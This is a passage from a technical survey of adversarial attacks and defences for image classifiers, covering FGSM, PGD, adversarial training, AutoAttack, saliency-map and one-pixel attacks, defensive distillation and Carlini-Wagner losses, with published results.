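4. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, which changes each value by one grey level per step, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 16, this gives 20 steps, four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the allowed region.

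An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only turn one breed of sled dog into another, because the dataset has so many similar classes. To produce more interesting mistakes, "Adversarial examples in the physical world" introduced a targeted version that picks the class the network considers least likely for the original image and takes steps that lower the loss for that class.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the classifier Inception v3. FGSM halved the accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest value tested. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method was more effective than FGSM when ε was below 48, and the least-likely-class version made the network mislabel most images even when ε was fairly small. On a linear model,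 FGSM would have kept improving as ε grew, and the repeated methods could not have beaten it.

A made-up example with two pixels shows what can go wrong with one step. Suppose that changing them by a and b raises the loss by

a + b − 8ab,

and that neither change may exceed 0.3 in size. The gradient is (1 − 8b, 1 − 8a), which is (1, 1) at the original image.

| Method | Changes (a, b) | Rise in loss |
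|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.3, 0.3) | −0.12 |
| Basic iterative method, steps of 0.1 | alternates between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) | 0.12 and 0.08 |
| The same steps, starting from (0.05, −0.15) | (0.15, −0.05), (0.25, −0.15), (0.3, −0.25), (0.3, −0.3) | 0.72 |

FGSM overshoots and leaves the loss lower than before. The basic iterative method turns back when the gradient reverses, but it then steps back and forth forever because the two pixels always move together. Starting from a different point lets the pixels move separately, and the method then reaches the highest loss in the allowed region in four steps.

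Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the random start standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, a general method for optimisation under constraints:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here L is the loss, θ are the network's parameters, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. Under L-infinity, projecting means clipping each value, as in the basic iterative method. Under L2, it means shrinking the perturbation to length ε if it is longer. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, and can restart from others and keep the best result. Restarts are useful because some random starts can still end in the back-and-forth, as they would in the two-pixel example.

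### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues presented attack and defence as two halves of one problem. The defender wants the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average is over images x with labels y, and δ may be any perturbation within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by much, whichever method the attacker uses. Solving the problem would therefore protect against a whole class of perturbations.

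In practice, the defender attacks each batch of training images with PGD, using the network's current parameters, and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because a step down the gradient computed at the worst perturbation also lowers the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because rectified linear units are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

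Goodfellow's team had already reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using FGSM. They gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and they recomputed the FGSM versions throughout training. A maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error on FGSM examples at 86% to 90%.

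Those figures come from the same one-step attack that supplied the training examples, which makes the defence look better than it is. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks learned to resist FGSM but not PGD. They cited a reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 as an example of how misleading an FGSM-only test can be. That accuracy can't hold against every attack, because with a budget of 0.5 or more an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

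Training against PGD worked much better. Mądry and colleagues trained networks with 40 PGD steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. The table shows each network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training number of steps | 93.2% | 50.0% |
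| Strongest PGD (MNIST: 100 steps, 20 restarts; CIFAR-10: 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

For comparison, FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Robustness also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered images with ordinary training.

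PGD training takes a lot of compute because every training step includes a whole attack. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the usual ten-step attack multiplies the compute for each training step by nine. Researchers therefore still try to make one-step training work. The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network stays accurate on clean images but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks kept 61.58% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but at 8/255 they had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Apparently the loss is close enough to linear for one step at the smaller budget but not at the larger one.

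*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapses in about half its runs, and adds a guard against the collapse. With the guard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.45%. Only a multi-step method that takes several times as much computation did better in the paper's comparison.

### Whether PGD is the strongest gradient attack

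Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find much higher losses than PGD does. As evidence, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another, yet their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, but said these would be hard to find with gradients. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, which the linear explanation would not predict.

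The conjecture held up well for their own networks. Croce and Hein (2020) tested them with a stronger set of attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The strongest single attack on the MNIST network did not use gradients, so that result does not count against the conjecture.

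PGD was much less reliable as a test of other people's defences. A CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under an improved version of PGD that maximised cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell to zero when Croce and Hein used the same search to maximise a different loss. The conjecture is about how high an attacker can push a given loss, whereas the attacker's goal is a wrong label.

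Croce and Hein compared the effects of the search and the loss on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, the best standard PGD setting left an average accuracy of 54.84%. A better search lowered this only to 54.00%, and changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%. So Mądry and colleagues were nearly right about the search, and most of the attack's weakness came from the loss.

Cross-entropy fails as a loss for PGD when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example by 100 does not change the label, but it brings the probability of the first class so close to 1 that a computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Some defences hide their gradients in this way, intentionally or not.

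Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, this is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 when all the logits are 100 times larger. It becomes positive only when the predicted label is wrong.

Their improved search, Auto-PGD (APGD), also removes the need to choose a step size, so the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and keeps part of the previous movement as momentum. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it continues from the best point found so far.

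### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two forms of APGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack, a test that anyone can run without tuning. The components are:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine target classes.
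- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradients.

Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps, and Square Attack can query the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts toward the network's score only if all four attacks fail on it, which means going through 1,900 gradient steps as well as those queries.

Combining attacks matters because each one fails badly on some networks. On a network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%. The two APGD attacks reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four together reduced it to 18.50%, because some images that withstood one attack were misclassified under another. For all but one of 49 defended networks without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10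 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8.

AutoAttack has become the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports FGSM and PGD results alongside it. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which raises the measured accuracy by about 0.5 points. AutoAttack is too strong for comparing undefended models, since it pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025).

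### Fixing the budget or minimising the change

AutoAttack includes both kinds of attack described at the start. APGD, like FGSM and PGD, fixes the budget and maximises a loss. FAB, like L-BFGS, minimises the change needed to produce a wrong label.

When an attack minimises the change to each image, the resulting distances show how many images an attacker could alter successfully within any budget ε. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new ε, although an attacker can approximate the smallest change by bisecting on ε.

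Attacks that look for the smallest change, such as FAB, leave an image right at the decision boundary, where a slight variation may restore the correct label. Croce and Hein therefore left FAB out of their tests on classifiers with random components. A fixed-budget attack keeps raising the loss past the boundary, which helps the adversarial example transfer to other models. Adversarial training also requires a fixed-budget attack, because its inner problem is to maximise the loss within a budget.

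When the attacks work properly, the choice between them makes little difference to measured robustness. On 24 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, targeted APGD and FAB gave robust accuracies within 2.5 points of each other. The exception was a network by Chan and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 0.53% under APGD and 58.13% under FAB. Either kind of attack can overestimate robustness, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that there is none.

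### RobustBench and the limits of the defence

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defended networks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence, and lists the lowest accuracy from either method as the "best known". RobustBench normally excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because these features often obstruct gradient attacks without adding much real robustness.

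In April 2026, the most robust network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a best-known robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this 2024 network using 300 million synthetic training images, and it labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Mądry's network is listed at 44.04%, and an ordinarily trained network scores 0.0%.

The second entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls it the most robust. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the Bartoldson network, which removes small variations in the network's internal features and also interferes with gradients. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that a substantial benefit remained under an adaptive attack stronger than PGD. However, when attackers used a smooth substitute for the operation during backpropagation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without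 MeanSparse, which shows that the apparent gain came from a weaker attack.

Other entries show similar gaps. The accuracy of Xiao's network fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites Margin Decomposition, an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. The remaining error may be small for the best networks on the leaderboard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested several of them with BETA, an attack that directly maximises a wrong class's lead over the correct one, and got results close to AutoAttack's.

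A leaderboard for one norm is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. Talluri describes a study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below that of random guessing.

Defended networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks average 87.49% accuracy on these images, about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design. None of the 98 dates from after 2024. One likely reason is that researchers have moved on to language models. *Position* (2025) describes this shift and calls progress slow even on the "toy" problem of small perturbations.

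Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks of different sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their best network. They estimated that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then available.

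They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on AutoAttack images is also about 90%, because about one in ten no longer looks like its original label. A budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some of these tiny images show. A perfect score on the benchmark would therefore not mean perfect vision, because on those images a network is marked wrong for giving the same answer as a person.

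## Papernot et al. (2015): changing a few chosen pixels

FGSM and PGD change almost every pixel by a small amount. Papernot and colleagues designed their attack for the L0 measure, so it changes as few pixels as possible, each by as much as possible. Later papers call this targeted white-box attack the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. Papernot and colleagues expected it to be especially useful on inputs that are harder to alter than images, such as malware files.

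### The forward derivative

To choose the right pixels, an attacker has to know how each pixel affects each class. The forward derivative is a matrix that holds this information:

∇F(X) = [∂Fⱼ(X)/∂xᵢ], for every input value i and every output j.

Mathematicians call such a matrix a Jacobian. For a 784-pixel digit and ten classes, it has 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues compute it forwards, first working out how fast the first hidden layer changes with each pixel, then using the chain rule to get the same rates for each later layer up to the output.

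The input gradient that FGSM uses has only 784 entries, because it is the derivative of the loss, which combines all the outputs into one number. A formula from Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, makes the relationship clear. With Z for the logits, F for the probabilities and t for the label the attacker wants,

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ.

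The left-hand side is the cross-entropy gradient with its sign reversed. The right-hand side is a sum of entries from the forward derivative of the logits, with weights set by the current probabilities. An attacker who has the whole matrix can combine its entries differently. Papernot and colleagues call their approach "much more powerful" than gradient descent on the loss, but both start from the same derivatives.

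Their first example is a network small enough to plot, with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output. They trained it to compute logical AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. They determine the correct output by rounding each input to 0 or 1, so (1, 0.43) counts as (1, 0) and the correct output is 0.

The network's output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37), which rounds to the correct answer, 0, but 0.95 at (1, 0.43), which rounds to 1. The second input differs by only 0.06 (the paper gives 0.05), so the output rises 14 times as fast as the input over this interval. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes here and is small wherever either input is close to 0, so (1, 0.4) is a better starting point for an attacker than (1, 0). The example is a little artificial, because the training set apparently contained only the four corner cases, and nothing in those cases required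 the network to switch at 0.5 instead of about 0.4.

### Scoring the pixels

An adversarial saliency map gives every pixel a score for how much the attacker would gain by brightening it. For target class t, the score of pixel i is

S(X, t)[i] = 0 if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0,

S(X, t)[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ| otherwise.

If ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ is negative, brightening the pixel would lower the output for the target class, so the pixel scores zero. It also scores zero if the sum is positive, because brightening it would raise the outputs for the other classes overall, and the target class has to overtake them. For the remaining pixels, the product increases with how much brightening raises the target class's output and lowers the others. A second map, with the signs reversed, scores pixels for darkening.

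Papernot and colleagues compute the map from the logits because the softmax function produces extreme derivatives that make the map less accurate. Logits can all rise together, so both conditions are necessary. If the outputs were probabilities, which add up to 1, one condition would be redundant because any rise in the target class would equal the total fall in the others. The score would then be the square of the target's derivative. With logits, very few single pixels satisfy both conditions.

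The attack therefore looks for pairs of pixels, adding up their derivatives before it applies the conditions. The paper gives this example:

| Pixels brightened | Effect on the target class | Effect on all other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The first pixel fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second fails because it slightly lowers the target. Together they satisfy both conditions easily. Larger groups might work better, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

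On MNIST digits, the whole attack runs as follows:

1. Put all 784 pixels in the search set.
2. Compute the forward derivative of the logits at the current image.
3. Score every pair of pixels in the search set and choose the best pair.
4. Add θ = 1 to both pixels, which makes them fully white, and remove them from the set.
5. Stop if the network gives the target label, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if the set is empty. Otherwise, return to step 2.

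The first round compares 306,936 pairs. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the pair that looks best in each round and never undoes a change. Smaller or negative values of θ led to more changed pixels.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that labelled 99.41% of test digits correctly. They took 30,000 digits and tried to make the network label each one as each of the nine other digits, 270,000 attacks in all. When the attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112, it produced the chosen label 97.10% of the time. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784, and each took less than a second. A version that darkened pixels worked only 64.7% of the time.

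A change to an image can be small in L0 distance but large in L2 distance. If 32 pixels go from black to white, the L2 distance is √32, or about 5.7, which is twice the distance between the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's example.

Some digits were much harder to attack than others. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were difficult to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that the difficult pairs needed more changes to leave the original class, but about as many as other pairs to get from there to the target. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some digits. This doesn't explain why 1 is such a difficult target, but the attack can only add white pixels, and a 1 has very few of them.

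They measured the hardness of each pair of digits by running the attack with nine different pixel limits, from 0.3% to 38.3%, and integrating the average distortion over the success rate. To predict hardness without running an attack, they used the "adversarial distance", which is 1 minus the share of pixels (in practice, pairs of pixels) with a non-zero score in the first saliency map. The distance is close to 1 when few pixels can help the attacker. Distances averaged over pairs of digits showed a pattern similar to the measured hardness.

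Papernot and colleagues then recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The participants named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They got about 90% right when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. These results show that people still read most altered digits as the original digit. They don't support the paper's conclusion that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", because nobody asked the participants whether an image looked altered. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, point out that changes to about 4% of the pixels can be obvious.

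### The cost of searching for pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner tried to run the attack on ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, each with three colour values. Searching all pairs of these 268,203 values would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations at every step. Without the pair search, the success rate "falls off dramatically", so they list JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image. Their own L0 attack, which starts with all the pixels and removes the unimportant ones from the set it changes, succeeded on every image.

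Their 0% is a judgement that the attack would take too much computation, not a measured success rate. It also covers a version of JSMA that uses probabilities instead of logits, for which that argument is weaker. In that version the score depends only on the target's derivative, so the best pair is always the two pixels with the highest derivatives, and sorting finds them.

JSMA also changes more pixels than necessary on small images. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average, while JSMA changed 56 when using logits and 45 when using probabilities. JSMA's averages are higher than the 32 pixels in the original paper partly because Carlini and Wagner set no limit on how many pixels it could change.

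One cause of the waste is that the saliency map treats every logit as equally important. Suppose brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. Combey and colleagues describe an image with probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first three classes and zero for the rest, where the attacker wants the second class. The attacker only needs to overtake the first class, but JSMA's sum gives the same weight to all the others. They fix this by multiplying each competing class's derivative by its probability. A further version also multiplies by how far each pixel can still change, since a pixel that is already nearly white can't contribute much. Both versions were faster than the original and changed fewer pixels.

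Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, removed two other restrictions. At each step, their version considers every class as a possible target, and it considers both brightening and darkening pixels. On MNIST, it succeeded on every digit and changed an average of 14.9 pixels, though it only has to produce any wrong label, which is easier than producing a specific one.

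Later results are mixed on whether logits were a better choice than probabilities. On an undefended MNIST network, Wiyatno and Xu needed to change 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits, counting only the easiest target for each digit. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed 110 pixels with probabilities and 58 with logits for random targets. Probabilities also fail on extremely confident networks because their derivatives round to zero, as the cross-entropy gradient does in PGD.

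JSMA is still practical for small inputs. Combey and colleagues report that a standard implementation makes nine adversarial digits in two seconds on a laptop, and that people use the attack to test intrusion and anomaly detection systems.

### One pixel

Su and colleagues reduced the L0 limit to a single pixel. Their black-box attack needs only the network's output probabilities. It uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. Each round, it combines existing candidates to make 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its predecessor if it raises the probability of the target class more. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

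In the paper's best-known result, altering one pixel changed the label of 63.53% to 72.85% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. These images came from a modified test set on the competition site Kaggle that contains blurred, rotated and noisy pictures, and the networks had already misclassified some of them. On correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, the success rate was 22.60% to 35.20%, or 3.56% to 6.00% when the attack had to produce a specific wrong label. On ImageNet, the attack changed AlexNet's label for 16.04% of 150 photographs.

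Comparison with random search shows how much the Kaggle result depends on the evolutionary method. Repeatedly giving a random pixel a random colour fooled two of the three networks on 49.70% and 41.72% of the images, but the third on only 15.57%. When it could change three pixels, the evolutionary attack fooled one network on 86.53% of the Kaggle images.

Su and colleagues suggest that their one-pixel results weaken the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes add up. But the two kinds of attack are hardly comparable. Successful one-pixel attacks on the Kaggle images changed each of the pixel's colour values by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255, and a large change to one influential pixel can also flip a purely linear model's classification, as in the four-pixel example. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) treats vulnerability to the two kinds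 of attack as separate weaknesses and notes that a network may have either without the other.

### Recent L0 attacks

JSMA adds pixels one pair at a time. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, let gradient descent choose the whole set at once. The difficulty is that L0 is a count, which jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and so has no useful gradient. They replace the count with a smooth approximation, in which a change of size d to one value contributes

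d² / (d² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.01 then counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 1 as almost exactly 1. Each step of the attack lowers the sum of two terms, this count divided by the number of values and a loss that reaches zero once the network mislabels the image. These steps alone would leave tiny changes everywhere, so after each one the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the network mislabels the image and lowers it otherwise.

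This white-box attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. In the paper's main comparison, it eventually succeeded on every image. The median number of changed values was 9 and 16 for two MNIST networks, 11 to 32 of 3,072 for four CIFAR-10 networks, and 3 to 23 for four ImageNet networks. The attack took about one to six seconds per image on the ImageNet networks. Most of the networks tested had been trained against other kinds of perturbation. Cinà and colleagues count each colour value separately. They also count images the network already gets wrong as needing no changes, which lowers the medians for inaccurate networks.

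*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses a smooth version of L0, but lets the attacker choose whether to minimise the number of single values, whole pixels or groups of neighbouring pixels that the attack changes. It reports 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

For a fixed number of pixels, the standard test is now sparse-AutoAttack. It combines two forms of Sparse-PGD, which adapts PGD to choose pixels as well as their values, with Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and keeps the swaps that help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines why an attack that has the gradient would still need random search. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while an L0 attack may change a pixel from black to white. On two ImageNet networks, the paper tested the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted benefit.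 The gradient predicted that changing one of them would reduce the correct class's lead by 0.07 to 0.08, but on average the lead grew by 0.02 to 0.05. JSMA relies on the same kind of prediction and never checks whether a change helped.

The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to pick candidate swaps but keeps only those that reduce the correct class's lead. The table shows how many images each network still labels correctly under three attacks.

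| Network | Pixels allowed | σ-zero | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 1,024 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 50 of 50,176 | 5.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Five trained against L-infinity attacks, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 1,024 | 18.8–28.3% | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% |
| Two trained against Sparse-PGD, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 1,024 | 78.4%, 85.8% | 35.2%, 61.3% | 34.8%, 58.0% |

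σ-zero does worse here than in its own paper, where it beat the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. Cinà and colleagues gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps and counted colour values, whereas *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* allowed 10,000 steps and counted whole pixels.

Training against L-infinity attacks gives little protection when an attacker can change 20 pixels freely. Training against Sparse-PGD helps much more, but testing such a network with Sparse-PGD alone exaggerates the benefit. One of the two networks in the last row kept about 75% accuracy under either form of Sparse-PGD, but Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 35.2%.

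## Carlini and Wagner (2016): a stronger search for the smallest change

The group that designed JSMA also designed a defence against it, called defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that the defence cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner suspected that the adversarial examples still existed and that JSMA was failing to find them, so they built a better search.

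### Defensive distillation

Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress networks, by training a small network to reproduce the class probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same architecture, because they wanted resistance to attack and not a smaller model. Their method relies on a softmax function with an extra constant T, the temperature:

Fᵢ = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T).

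Ordinary networks use T = 1. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network at that temperature to reproduce those probabilities.
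4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a plain label. For example, a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues hoped that training on these probabilities would make the network's output change less when an image is changed slightly.

They ran JSMA 900 times at each temperature, with a limit of 112 changed values per image:

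| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that it also cut FGSM's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

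At T = 100, the gradients had almost disappeared for most of the CIFAR-10 test images. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network and did not see how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it.

### Why the gradients vanished

Defensive distillation may also have seemed to work because it makes the logits much larger. During training at temperature 100, the softmax function divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to compensate. When the defender resets the temperature to 1, the division stops but the logits stay large. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

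Suppose an ordinary network assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to an image, and its distilled counterpart assigns 200, 100 and 0. The probability p of the top class changes with that class's logit at a rate of p(1 − p).

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 200, 100, 0 |
| Probability of the top class | 0.67 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Rate of change, p(1 − p) | 0.22 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

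As with PGD on very confident networks, the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to 0, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy for a wrong target label still has a usable gradient, but a program that computes the target's probability before taking its logarithm may round that probability to 0.

But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't move any decision boundary, so the same small perturbation that changes the ordinary network's label in this example would also change the distilled network's. Depriving attackers of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking.

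In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) undid this effect by dividing the logits by T before applying the softmax function. They also made two smaller changes to JSMA. The modified attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, but they caution that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

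FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Choosing the loss

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner looked for an attack that would work without a special correction for each defence. Like the L-BFGS attack, theirs minimises a sum of distance and loss, but they put the constant on the loss:

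minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

They required f to be zero or less exactly when the network gives the target label t, and tested seven functions intended to do this. The best was the margin between logits:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 ).

This is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest of the others. If the attacker wants the second class in the example above, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1 for the ordinary network and 200 − 100 = 100 for the distilled one. In both networks, raising the target's logit by 1 lowers f by 1, so the gradient does not vanish. Once the target class leads, f stays at zero and only the distance term affects the search. Minimizing that term moves the image back towards the original until it is about to lose the target label.

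On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the margin loss always produced an adversarial example. Three losses built from raw probabilities succeeded 44% to 55% of the time. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, also always succeeded, but its average distortion was about a quarter higher than the margin loss's. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses, which does not match these success rates. Another loss performed nearly as well as the margin loss, but its printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, so it is unclear what the code computed.

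Carlini and Wagner attribute the margin's advantage to how the target's logit and probability change between the original image and the adversarial one. Along the straight line from one to the other, the logit rises almost linearly, so a single value of c can balance distance against loss the whole way. The probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start, so c has to be enormous to move the image at all (10⁶ on average for one of the probability losses). Once the curve steepens, that same c makes the loss overwhelm the distance term, and the search moves towards the target label while doing little to keep the change small.

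The margin has outlasted the rest of the attack. Croce and Hein's DLR loss, for instance, is a rescaled margin.

### Keeping pixels in range and setting the constant

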